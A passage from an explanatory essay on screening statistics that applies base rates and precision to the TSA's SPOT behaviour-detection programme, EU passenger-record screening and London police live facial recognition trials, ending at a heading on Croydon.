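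Suppose those 23 trips were the only ones by terrorists among the two billion boardings. The true number is unknown, but this gives a base rate of about one in 87 million. If officers had referred the passenger on every one of those trips, and had made no more referrals than they did, **only one referral in 6,600 would have been of a terrorist.**

### Four to 52 times better than chance?

The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, commissioned a study of whether SPOT worked and published it in April 2011. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers questioned and searched 71,589 passengers chosen by a random procedure. The study compared them with 23,265 passengers whom officers had referred because of their SPOT points. It counted passengers as high-risk if they had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited items, or if police arrested them. Depending on the measure, SPOT was between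 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger.

The study was right to include a random comparison group, which gives an estimate of the base rate that arrest counts cannot, but GAO objected to how the study used it. The officers doing the searches knew which passengers had been picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. The random picks also started with few or no points, while the other passengers had already reached the first threshold and were closer to the score at which officers called the police. Because police could arrest only the passengers they met, this difference may have considerably inflated the advantage on arrests for passengers selected by behaviour.

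The selection was not always random either. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and took the seventh passenger. Managers at several airports excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. These exclusions may have biased the comparison against SPOT, because the excluded passengers were probably low-risk and leaving them out would have raised the random group's hit rate. The timing also differed, with 61% of the random searches and 33% of the SPOT referrals taking place between July and September 2010.

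The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It argued that GAO had used different statistics from the study's and reached misleading conclusions, that research on lying in other settings has little relevance to airports, and that GAO had not considered all the available evidence, including unpublished government research. It also said that SPOT was meant only to notice fear or stress and send the person for a closer look, not to identify liars or terrorists. GAO answered that it had first repeated the analysis with the study's own methods and had reviewed the unpublished research that officials gave it. It added that the TSA had described the aim in its strategic plan as finding people who intended harm.

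In its extended analysis, GAO found that 18 of 41 signs on the checklist were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, while 20 were more common among other passengers. GAO considered the underlying records too unreliable to support firm conclusions, so this analysis is weak evidence against the list. The study's evidence in favour of the list was also weak.

Even if SPOT were 52 times better than random selection, the study's best figure, it would have been little use against terrorists. Between 2004 and 2008, officers referred about one boarding passenger in 13,000. Random selection at that rate would refer one terrorist in 13,000, and SPOT would refer about one in 250. With 23 trips by terrorists in a little over four years, officers would refer a terrorist roughly once every 47 years.

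The wider research gives little reason to expect even that. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which together pooled more than 400 studies of lie detection. On average, people told lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If observers do equally well with liars and honest people, the likelihood ratio is 54 divided by 46, or about 1.2, so judging that someone is lying barely raises the odds that they are. The cameras in the stadium example had a ratio of 900.

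An experiment at an airport outside the United States, published in 2010, suggests that officers may respond more to passengers' physical attributes than to their behaviour. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to be sent on for further questioning. The researchers noticed that the two groups looked different, so they drew a new comparison group matched on physical attributes, and the difference in questioning disappeared. They concluded that the earlier result "was more the result of profiling" than of watching behaviour. The study was small and examined a programme similar to SPOT.

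Five of 25 randomly chosen SPOT officers told GAO they had seen profiling at their own airports, and the other 20 said they had not. Nobody could measure any racial disparity in referrals because the referral database had no field for race. Referral rates also varied among SPOT officers, from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work over two years. The airport where they worked explained more of the variation than any other factor the auditors examined, though differences between passengers could account for part of this variation.

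The TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (July 2017) found that 175 of them gave no valid evidence for the signs they were cited to support. Most were sources such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. For 28 of the 36 signs, the TSA had no valid evidence.

### Why fifteen coincidences are not surprising

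Pollanen's 2025 paper on surveillance shows why it can be badly wrong to assume that a long checklist is safer than a short one because fifteen odd things about a passenger must mean more than one.

His example is a system like the one in his two neighbourhoods, but with 1,000 indicators for each person instead of 100. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them. The chance of matching 15 indicators specified in advance is 0.005^15, or about 3 in 10^35, so it will almost certainly never happen to anyone. But the system flags people who match any 15 of the 1,000, and there are about 7 × 10^32 possible sets of 15.

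The number of matches per innocent person averages 1,000 × 0.005, which is 5. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution closely. Writing λ for the average and m for the number of matches needed, the chance of a false alert is:

q = 1 − (sum of e^(−λ) × λ^j / j! for j from 0 to m − 1)

With λ = 5 and m = 15, q is about 0.0226%. A city of one million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts, even though each set of coincidences is nearly impossible on its own. If the city also held one real target and the system was certain to flag that person, precision would be about 0.4%.

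The result depends heavily on the settings. Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 would reduce false alerts to about one in three million people, but more targets would get through. If the agency instead adds another 1,000 indicators of the same kind and leaves the threshold at 15, the average rises to 10 matches and more than 8% of innocent people are flagged, or over 80,000 in the city. Pollanen proves that such systems go abruptly from reliable to unreliable as data accumulate, so an agency that kept buying new data sources could pass that point without changing any rule.

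His basic model assumes that an innocent person is equally likely to match each indicator and that matches are independent. The assumption of equal chances hardly matters as long as every chance is small, because the number of false alerts then depends almost entirely on the sum of the chances.

The number of false alerts depends heavily on whether the indicators are independent. Suppose the 1,000 indicators came in 200 groups of five, and the five in a group always matched together. The average would still be five matches per person, but three matching groups would be enough to reach 15. About 8% of innocent people would have that many, so the city would have some 80,000 false alerts instead of 226. Real indicators are rarely so closely linked, but they often overlap. A passenger who is afraid of flying may fidget, shift about and avoid eye contact, and an officer who adds points for all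 three is counting the same fear three times. Software that searches camera footage for suspicious behaviour can make the same mistake.

SPOT differed from Pollanen's system. Its list had 94 signs in the 2013 account, nobody knows how often innocent passengers show each of them, and officers referred only about 76 passengers per million boardings. The model covers only innocent people, so it cannot show how many targets a checklist would find. It does show that the number of matches required to flag someone can't be interpreted without knowing how many matches an ordinary person has.

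### Passenger records in the European Union

The EU screens air travellers using their booking records, which is closer to what Pollanen describes. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passenger name records (PNR) to a special unit in each member state. The records cover 19 categories of data, including names, forms of payment and identity documents. Software compares them with police and border databases, or with criteria set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Each automatic match is an alert, which a member of staff must check before the unit passes the person's details to the police, customs or border guard.

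In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the directive in a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group. The court let the system stand but narrowed it. According to Wernick and colleagues, a state may screen all flights within the EU only when it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must choose particular routes or travel patterns where there are grounds for screening. The screening generally may not rely on self-learning systems, which could change the criteria without human intervention. Staff must discard a match if they have no reasonable suspicion about the person, or if they have reason to think the match is discriminatory.

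Most of these conditions concern who gets screened and whether the treatment is fair. Wernick and colleagues argue that neither the directive nor the Court deals with the base rate problem, although the directive's preamble asks for criteria that minimise the number of innocent people identified. They describe the Court's safeguards as resting on a "legal fiction". They cite an estimate that a PNR system with 99.9% accuracy would produce 500,000 false alerts a year in the EU, which corresponds to a false alert rate of 0.1% among 500 million passengers. Removing discrimination from the software would not reduce this number, because most of the errors come from the rarity of the targets.

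The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019 human checkers had rejected at least five of every six people identified by the automatic processing. They relied on the human check to deal with these wrong matches, but set no limit on how many would be too many.

A check that rejects five matches in six can improve precision at most sixfold. If one automatic match in 1,000 were right, at best one in about 167 would be right after the check. Passing the check does not prove that a match is right, and Wernick and colleagues point out that the Court never defined a true match. Because the criteria and the accuracy of the systems are secret, outsiders cannot work out the precision before or after the check.

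A false PNR match may still do less harm than a SPOT referral. If staff discard it before the flight lands, the passenger loses no time and probably never hears of it. But if staff fail to discard it, the passenger may not know why an officer has stopped them, and will find the match hard to contest.

### The case for deterrence

The TSA had a better argument for SPOT than the arrests it led to, which was that officers who watch people might catch an attacker with a new kind of weapon that metal detectors and X-ray machines would miss. The TSA describes its security as layers, any one of which might stop an attack, and it wanted this layer to deter terrorists as well as find them. Homeland Security told GAO that removing one layer could weaken others. There were also a few suggestive cases. In one, according to the TSA, two teams of officers separately picked out the same extremist for questioning.

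Low precision alone does not refute this argument. If SPOT were 52 times better than chance, about one in 1.7 million referrals would be a terrorist. At 13 minutes each, those referrals would take about 41 years of passengers' time, less than one lifetime. Someone who believed the referrals would save an airliner could reasonably accept that, just as a screening programme accepts many needless recalls to find one cancer. The calculation leaves out the money spent, about $900 million between 2007 and 2012, and the humiliation of being searched. It also depends on the figure of 52, for which there is no good evidence.

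The value of a screening layer depends on how many attackers it stops that the other layers miss. If the other layers stop 80% of attackers, adding one that catches one in 250 of the remainder would cut the share who get through from 20% to 19.92%.

Deterrence could be worth more than detection, because an attacker who stays at home never has to be detected. But it depends on what attackers believe about the officers, not on whether the checklist works. Officers who chose passengers at random might deter attackers just as well, with less risk of profiling. Deterrence therefore supports having officers at the checkpoint, but gives little support to scoring passengers on their behaviour.

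GAO's *Aviation Security* (September 2017) found that the TSA had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its security measures. Officials in the air marshal service, which puts armed officers on planes, pointed out that nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 2002. That would also be true if reinforced cockpit doors alone had prevented hijackings. A 2014 article in an al-Qaeda magazine was slightly better evidence of deterrence, because it encouraged attackers to avoid airports that used a certain security measure.

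Researchers at a centre funded by Homeland Security proposed a more direct test, in which undercover testers plan an attack and choose their own method. If testers who knew about the behaviour officers kept choosing airports or checkpoints without them, that would be some evidence of deterrence. To separate the effect of the checklist from that of the uniforms, one could tell some testers that the officers score behaviour and others that they pick people at random. Testers are not terrorists and risk nothing if they fail, so the results would be only a rough guide. The GAO (2017) page that tracks its recommendations now marks as implemented the one on exploring ways to assess deterrence.

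Detection is easier to test. Testers carrying forbidden items could join the queue without the officers' knowledge, just as police plant people in a crowd to test face recognition. Other staff could search passengers without knowing which of them had been picked at random. GAO also suggested in 2010 that the TSA study airport video of people later charged with terrorism offences, to see whether they had shown any of the listed signs. If they had not, training officers to spot those signs would not have helped. In October 2016 the TSA began covert tests of how well officers noticed certain signs. It completed a first phase at four airports and, as of August 2017, had no plans for more.

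By then the TSA had cut the budgeted number of behaviour officers from 3,131 to 2,660 and begun moving them into ordinary screening jobs. After the separate teams ended, screeners could still refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), which recommended closer checks that screeners were not profiling people unlawfully.

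## Police face recognition in the streets of Cardiff and London

Police who use live face recognition are looking for particular people, whereas SPOT officers were looking for a state of mind. An identity check can usually settle whether a face recognition alert was right, so false alerts are much easier to count than they were under SPOT. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police have both published their counts, and the early results were very poor.

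### From watchlist to stop

Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly, describes the Metropolitan Police's rules in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, which she wrote to argue against the technology. An officer of at least superintendent rank normally has to authorise a deployment and judge it proportionate. Most deployments go to "crime hotspots", areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rise in it, is in the top quarter for that part of the city.

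Staff compile the watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment. It can include people wanted by the courts or the police, people who must obey a court order, and sex offenders and others whom several agencies monitor together. The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.

The cameras usually sit on a van, though in Croydon the force has also fixed some to lampposts. They film everyone who walks by, but the images are good enough for the software to use only in a smaller area, which the College of Policing calls the zone of recognition. The software makes a template of each face in that zone and scores it from 0 to 1 against every image on the watchlist. A score above the threshold alerts officers nearby. If no score is high enough, the system deletes the template at once.

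An officer then checks the alert with the system operator's help, allowing for things like dim light or a lowered head, and decides whether to approach. The conversation may end in an arrest, a check that the person is obeying a court order, or an apology.

The College calls an alert a "false alert" if officers reject it from the pictures alone, and a "confirmed false alert" if they find out it is wrong only after speaking to the person. Both count towards the false alert rate.

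### Cardiff, Romford and Oxford Circus

South Wales Police ran face recognition on the crowds in Cardiff for the 2017 Champions League final, when about 170,000 people were in the city. The system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong, a precision of 7%, according to the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* (2018). If the cameras had scanned each of the 170,000 people once, the false alert rate would have been about 1.4%, slightly worse than the rate in the top row of the stadium table.

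The force said that officers took no action on the wrong matches and arrested nobody by mistake. It blamed the errors on poor photographs from UEFA, Interpol and other agencies, and on this being its first major use of the equipment. By the time the figures became news in 2018, overall precision had risen to 28%.

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017 the watchlist held 528 people, and 95 of the 96 alerts were false, according to a table compiled by Big Brother Watch. Two academics from the University of Essex observed the last six trials, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, from the control room and the street.

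In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) analysed 42 alerts from those six trials. Officers rejected 16 after looking at the pictures and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight. These counts can be used to calculate three different error rates.

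| Counted as errors | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 people whose identity check proved the match wrong | 22 people stopped | 64% |
| 16 alerts that officers rejected from the pictures | 42 alerts | 38% |
| 34 alerts that no identity check had proved right | 42 alerts | 81% |

Fussey and Murray relied on the first. The second uses the definition from reviewers of the South Wales trials, who counted a match as false if the operator thought it was. The third made the headlines. Thompson (2019) wrote in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that four out of five people identified were innocent, and that the Metropolitan Police had attacked the findings.

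Twenty of the 42 alerts never led to an identity check, so precision could have been between 19% and 67%. The true figure was probably near the bottom of that range, because some of the rejected matches will have been obvious mistakes, such as a person of the wrong age or sex.

The trials also revealed a kind of error that no face matcher can prevent. Officers built watchlists by retyping records from one database into another and sometimes taking screenshots of custody photographs, and some records were out of date by the time the cameras went on. The system occasionally recognised people correctly who were listed for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested them for something more minor.

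The force began operational use in February 2020. *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* (Dearden, 2020) describes the first two deployments to produce results. In Stratford the cameras scanned 4,600 faces against a list of more than 5,800 people and raised no alerts. At Oxford Circus on 27 February they scanned 8,600 faces against a list of almost 7,300. Seven of the eight alerts were wrong, and officers questioned five of the people wrongly flagged. The correct alert led to the arrest of a woman who had failed to appear in court over a serious assault on an emergency worker.

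### One afternoon, two error rates

Big Brother Watch put the error rate at Oxford Circus at 87.5%, because seven of the eight alerts were wrong. The police method divides the seven errors by the 8,600 faces scanned, which gives 0.081%. The campaigners object that, by this method, a force could scan 100,000 people, flag 17 of them, be wrong every time, and still report an error rate of 0.017%.

Both figures are correct, but only one depends heavily on how many listed people are in the crowd. If ten had walked past that afternoon instead of one, and the system had detected them all, it would still have flagged about seven strangers. The error rate per face would have stayed at about 0.08%, but the share of alerts that were wrong would have fallen from 87.5% to 41% with no change to the software.

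The rate per face is therefore the right one for comparing two products, or for predicting how many innocent people the next deployment will flag at the same threshold and watchlist size. But critics at the time were asking whether police were stopping the right people, which the rate per face does not measure.

The critics' figure also had a weakness. It was an accurate total, but it ran from 2016, which made it a poor guide to how the cameras were performing by 2023. Big Brother Watch's table of London deployments up to May 2023 lists 150 false alerts and 27 true ones, so 85% were wrong. But 95 of the false alerts came from the 2017 Carnival. The ten deployments that the table lists from January 2022 onwards produced 16 true alerts and three false ones. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* reports that a deployment there in July 2022 scanned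 about 15,600 people and raised four alerts, all of which the force recorded as true.

### Three million faces and ten false alerts

Garbett counts 23 Metropolitan Police deployments of the cameras in 2023 and 231 in 2025. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces. For that year, Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false. The cameras therefore produced about one true alert for every 1,500 faces and one false alert for every 315,000, with a precision of 99.5%.

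The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs each deployment in a separate row. From 6 January to 16 October 2026, the rows add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 false alerts. The watchlists ranged from 14,874 to 18,800 images, and the threshold was always 0.64.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
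| Oxford Circus, 27 February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 1,200 | 12.5% |
| London, year to September 2025 | 3.15 million | 2,077 | 10 | 315,000 | 99.5% |
| London, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 274,000 | 99.4% |

False alerts have also become rarer at the places where the early trials went worst. The force returned to Oxford Circus with the cameras four times in 2026 and scanned about 152,000 faces. The system raised 38 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false, and officers made 14 arrests. The 2020 error rate would have produced more than 120 false alerts. On the Carnival weekend in August 2026, the force used cameras at four sites around Notting Hill, and one alert in 221 was false.

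Most alerts are true when the false alert rate is below the base rate times the detection rate. That product is the number of true alerts per face scanned, which in London was about 0.066%. The false alert rate in the year to September 2025 was 0.0003%, about 200 times lower, so nearly all the alerts were right, although fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 triggered one. **A system can be precise even when its targets are rare.** In the stadium with five targets among 50,000 spectators, London's false alert rate would produce about one false alert every six matches. If the system still detected 90% of targets, its precision would be 97%.

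### What changed after 2020

At Oxford Circus in 2020, the odds that an alert was right were 1 to 7. In the year to September 2025 they were about 207 to 1, roughly 1,400 times better. The cameras now detect one listed person for every 1,500 faces instead of one in 8,600, which accounts for a factor of less than six. The remaining factor of about 250 came from a fall in false alerts per face. The first factor is uncertain because the 2020 detection rate is based on one person in one afternoon, but the second is so much larger that this hardly affects the conclusion that most of the improvement came from fewer false alerts.

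During the trials the Metropolitan Police moved to a more accurate algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, and then to better cameras. By February 2020 the force was using a later NEC version, according to its *Self assessment tool* (2020). In Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on face recognition for the force, also credits practice for the improvement. At least one experienced operator attends every deployment, and the system regularly has to recognise a police officer working nearby, to confirm that it still works.

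The threshold probably mattered as much. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the false alert rate was about one in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.6, and the laboratory saw no false alerts at 0.64. If the rate in the street had been one in 6,000, there would have been about 520 false alerts in the year to September 2025 instead of ten, and precision would have been about 80%. No law fixes the threshold. Chiswick has suggested that police might lower it during an emergency such as a terrorist attack, to miss fewer suspects. Precision would then fall when officers were most likely to treat an alert as dangerous.

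Today's watchlists are about two and a half times as long as the one used at Oxford Circus in 2020, which should have made false matches more common. Allowing for this growth, the chance that the system wrongly matches any one passer-by with any one image has fallen by a factor of about 500.

Garbett doubts the force's claim that it tailors the lists to each place. She thinks it takes one basic list and keeps adding to it, and compares the method to a fishing trawler. The Metropolitan Police log partly supports her. On 6 January 2026 the force had 16,843 images on its list in Ilford, in east London, and 16,834 in Harrow, in the north-west. Two lists drawn up from local intelligence would be unlikely to differ by only nine images.

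False alerts are now so rare that they give the force little reason to keep the watchlist short. At the 2026 rate, another 10,000 images would have added about nine false alerts in nine months. Any limit on the list's length has to come from a judgement about who deserves to be on it. Garbett reports that an average watchlist included 105 people under 18.

Placing cameras in hotspots increases the number of people on the watchlist who pass them. In Lewisham on 13 May 2026 the cameras raised 15 alerts among 7,158 faces, and in Leicester Square on 6 August they raised one among 28,189. The choice of location also determines who gets scanned. Garbett counts 145 deployments in 2025 in wards where the share of white residents was below the London average, and 86 in the other wards. At a false alert rate of one in 315,000, a resident who passed the cameras 500 times a year would have about a 0.16%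 chance of a false alert that year, if the scans were independent. The scanning itself and the stops of people whom the system correctly recognises are a heavier burden than false alerts.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The officers who decide which alerts were true work for the force that publishes the results. Big Brother Watch says that its observers saw people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that the force sometimes recorded these matches as true anyway. The Metropolitan Police now lists true alerts that nobody confirmed in a separate column, which contains about 50 of the 2,878 alerts in the 2026 log. Even if all of these were false, precision would still be just under 98%.

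Counting only arrests and ignoring the force's classification of alerts would give a minimum precision of 46% for the year to September 2025, since the Metropolitan Police says that no arrest followed a false alert. This minimum is nearly four times the figure at Oxford Circus in 2020.

The 2026 log lists all 17 false alerts as "confirmed", the College's term for mistakes that officers found only after speaking to the person. The column for false alerts that officers rejected from the pictures is zero throughout. In the year to September 2025, by contrast, officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged. Eight of the ten were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). Perhaps the officers of 2026 never doubted a wrong match when they saw the pictures, or perhaps staff no longer fill in the column.

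The log also has clerical errors. The entry for King's Cross on 16 May lists three alerts and three arrests, but no true or false alerts. A few such rows make the totals slightly uncertain, but not nearly enough to change the overall pattern.

The number of faces is less certain. The log marks it as an estimate, and some of the figures probably come from counting a sample and multiplying. Of the 16 deployments outside Croydon in January 2026, 15 have a face count that divides exactly by 15, which would be very unlikely if software had counted each face. The same person may also be counted repeatedly, such as a market trader who crosses the street ten times in a day. If the true number of faces were half the published one, the false alert rate would double, to about one in 137,000 for 2026. Precision would not change, because it depends only on the alerts.

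The log doesn't record misses, which the force could count only by seeding the crowd with people known to be on the watchlist. The closest substitute is the laboratory's detection rate of 89% at a threshold of 0.6, reported in Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. If that rate held in the street, the 2,067 true alerts in the year to September 2025 would imply about 255 misses. At the higher threshold of 0.64, the system must miss at least as many. If the real detection rate were 50%, the force would have missed as many listed people as it found, and its published figures would be the same.

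### True alerts without an arrest

In the year to September 2025, 962 of the 2,067 true alerts (47%) led to an arrest. For 2026, the log lists 1,496 arrests (52% of all alerts), 312 outcomes marked "other" and 1,051 marked "no action". Garbett counts 925 people in 2025 whom officers stopped because of an alert and then took no further action against. The Mayor of London told her that police need not give people a record of such a stop, so someone who is late for work because of one may have nothing to show an employer.

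In response to the Metropolitan Police's 2025 report, Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged "were not wanted for arrest", and that the cameras were therefore not finding serious wanted criminals as the police claimed. The force explains in *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* that it often uses the cameras to stop people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders. It wants to check on these people even when it has no grounds to arrest them.

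In July 2025, for example, the cameras in Lewisham flagged a man who was under a court order not to hide his internet history. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers found that he had a private browsing application, and he went to prison. Without the alert, he might have kept breaking the order for a long time.

The objection and the reply rely on different definitions of a target, as the arguments over SPOT did. Precision in the year to September 2025 was 99.5% if a target is anyone on the watchlist, but about 46% if a target is someone the police have reason to arrest, and lower still if officers would have made some of those arrests anyway. Even so, 46% is about 70 times the share of SPOT referrals that ended in arrest. But Big Brother Watch is right that the 99.5% figure does not mean the cameras found a fugitive 99.5% of the time.

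How much a stop without an arrest matters depends on why there was no arrest, and the log's "no action" column does not separate the reasons. Some people will have disappeared before an officer reached them, and others were probably obeying their court orders. At the 2025 Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Under the rule for acting on an alert, that 10% chance of finding a breach justifies a stop only if missing a breach is at least nine times as bad as stopping someone who has done nothing wrong that day. Many people would say it is, but this is less obvious for a minor court order. Garbett points out that judges who made some of these orders may not have foreseen that they would lead to repeated stops in the street.

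More accurate software will not reduce these stops, because it would miss people on the watchlist less often. Someone on the list who lives near a regular camera site can expect an alert each time he passes. Only a shorter list, or a rule against stopping someone officers checked last week, would help him.

The other missing comparison is with policing that doesn't use the cameras. The force made about five arrests per deployment in 2026, and Chiswick says the same number of officers would have made far fewer without the technology. She may well be right, since officers on patrol cannot memorise 18,000 faces. But when Garbett asked how many officers attend a deployment, the force refused to give a total, an average or a figure for any single date. A fair test would send equal numbers of officers to similar hotspots with and without the cameras, and compare what they achieved in the same hours.

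## Railway stations and a high street: the same method with different numbers of targets

Two trials of live face recognition in London come close to a controlled comparison. Each scanned about half a million faces with the threshold at 0.64, and each produced one false alert. The Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests in Croydon town centre, in south London. British Transport Police made no arrests from a match at railway stations.

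### Eighteen deployments and one alert

British Transport Police began the station trial on 11 February 2026, using NEC's NeoFace M40 software, which the National Physical Laboratory had tested for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Vans do not fit inside stations, so the force put cameras on the concourses. The force said in its FAQ that it was looking for serious offenders, and that the watchlist held only people of interest to the force, with every picture taken from its own custody records.

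Big Brother Watch (2026), in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, reports that the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces by June. By the end of July they had scanned more than 500,000 over 18 deployments, at a cost of £320,786, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026). The cameras had produced one alert, which was false.

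The Metropolitan Police get about one true alert for every 1,500 faces scanned on London's streets. At that rate, the first 330,000 faces at the stations would have produced about 220 true alerts, and 500,000 would have produced about 330. At the 2026 street rate of one false alert per 274,000 faces, the stations would have had about two false alerts. The number of false alerts was therefore normal, and the problem was that there were too few true ones.

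*'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes the force as saying it set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy". The Metropolitan Police use the same threshold, so it cannot explain the difference. The choice of whom to put on the watchlist is a better explanation. During the deployments, officers made 13 arrests without a face match. They also arrested four people, possibly among the 13, whom other forces wanted. The cameras would presumably have ignored those four, because the watchlist left out people who were of interest only to another force.

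The Metropolitan Police's 2026 deployment log helps separate the effect of the place from the effect of the list. On four days the force's vans stood beside main-line stations: King's Cross, Charing Cross, Waterloo and London Bridge.

| | Faces scanned | True alerts | False alerts | Faces per true alert | Images on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station concourses, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | none found | the transport police's own suspects |
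| Metropolitan Police beside four stations, 2026 | 94,581 | 25 | 1 | 3,800 | 17,674 to 18,251 |
| Croydon, January to March 2026 | 262,126 | 160 | 1 | 1,600 | 14,874 to 17,909 |
| Holyhead port, November 2025 | 7,512 | 2 | 0 | 3,800 | 1,942 to 4,868 |

Station crowds seem to contain about 40% as many targets as the average London street. But even at the rate the vans achieved beside the stations, 500,000 faces would have given about 130 true alerts. The trial gave none, which would have had a 5% chance of happening if the true average were three, so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about one true alert in 170,000 faces. Even that upper limit is more than 40 times lower than the rate just outside the stations.

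Poor detection is unlikely to account for all of this. If the system detected 89% of targets in the street, it would have had to detect only about 2% on the concourse for detection alone to explain the difference. People hurrying for a train with their heads down would not lower the rate that much, though a badly placed camera might. British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment Stage 2* (2026) mentions a "Blue Watchlist" to test system performance. If this means seeding the crowd with officers, and the cameras detected most of them, there must have been few targets on the concourse.

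The length of the list matters a lot here. Beside the stations, a list of about 18,000 images produced true alerts at a rate equivalent to 130 per 500,000 faces, or one for every 140 images on the list. If the people on the transport police's list had been just as likely to walk past, a list of 1,000 would have produced about seven true alerts, and a list of 100 fewer than one. So either the transport police's list was very short, or the people on it rarely used those stations at those times. The second is plausible, because the force covers railways across Great Britain and some of its suspects may live far from London.

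### A precision of zero

The only alert at the station was wrong, so precision was 0%. At the same threshold, only about one in 170 of the Metropolitan Police's street alerts is false. The station result suggests that precision was lower on the concourse than in the street, but it is almost no evidence that the algorithm was worse.

The trial's results are consistent with a long-run rate of one true alert per 500,000 faces at the stations. At that rate, and with the street's false alert rate of one per 274,000 faces, only about a third of alerts at the stations would be true, compared with 99% in the street.

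Raising the threshold would have made the single false alert less likely, but it could not have found anybody. Changing the list or the stations would have been more useful. If the transport police had used the Metropolitan Police's lists and matched its results beside the four stations, the 500,000 scans might have led to about 85 arrests. But many of the true alerts would have been for people whose offences were less serious than those the transport police were looking for. A force that widens its list to improve its figures should have to justify each new category of person, not only the extra arrests.

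The force could have estimated the yield before it started. Its published answers cite the Metropolitan Police's experience of about one incorrect recognition in 230,000, which implies about two false alerts in 500,000 faces. They don't estimate how many listed people would walk past, though whether the scanning is worthwhile depends on that number. A trial can be worth running to find the number, but 330,000 faces without a true alert was already a fairly clear sign that it was low.

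Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, told reporters that a shop can count it as success if thieves stay away, whereas for police who set out to catch suspects, success means catching them. British Transport Police nevertheless announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026) that its trial would run until November and extend to Underground stations, starting with Victoria on 11 August. Liang (2026) reported the expansion under the headline *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The force has promised a full assessment when the pilot is complete.

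### How much one false alert can tell

A false alert rate of one in 500,000 is a very loose estimate when it comes from a single false alert in 500,000 faces. If false alerts are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, as the coincidences in Pollanen's surveillance example did. With an average of λ false alerts per trial, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), and the chance of getting at most one is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

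The exact 95% interval contains every λ for which both of these chances are at least 2.5%. The first condition gives a lower limit of 0.025 and the second an upper limit of 5.57. Dividing the number of faces by each limit gives the range of rates compatible with the result:

| | Faces scanned | Highest compatible rate | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations, count in June | 330,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 13 million |
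| Stations, whole six months | 500,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Croydon, whole pilot | 470,000 | 1 in 84,000 | 1 in 19 million |

The range spans a factor of about 220, however many faces the cameras scanned. It still rules out a rate as high as one in 6,000, which would have produced about 80 false alerts at the stations, but it cannot show whether concourses are better or worse than high streets. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the table shows, because false alerts tend to fall on the same people.

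A trial with no false alerts has the same problem. In November 2025 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, tried live face recognition on ferry passengers at the port of Holyhead in Wales, as part of immigration enforcement. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) lists eight deployments, with a total of 7,512 faces. There were two alerts, both correct, and one arrest or other disposal.

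Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the trial had a target false alert rate of 0.1%. With no errors in 7,512 scans, one can be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 2,500, or 0.04%. So the system met its target, but the target was undemanding. London's street cameras have a false alert rate more than 100 times lower than one in 2,500, and at London's rate a trial as small as Holyhead's would nearly always finish without a false alert.

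With two true alerts, Holyhead's cameras found a target about as often as the vans beside the London stations did, although Holyhead's list was never more than about a quarter as long as London's. Perhaps the list suited the place, since everyone taking a ferry has to pass through the port. Two alerts are too few to be sure, because they are compatible with rates from one true alert in 1,000 faces to one in 31,000.

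### Did the cameras cut crime in Croydon?

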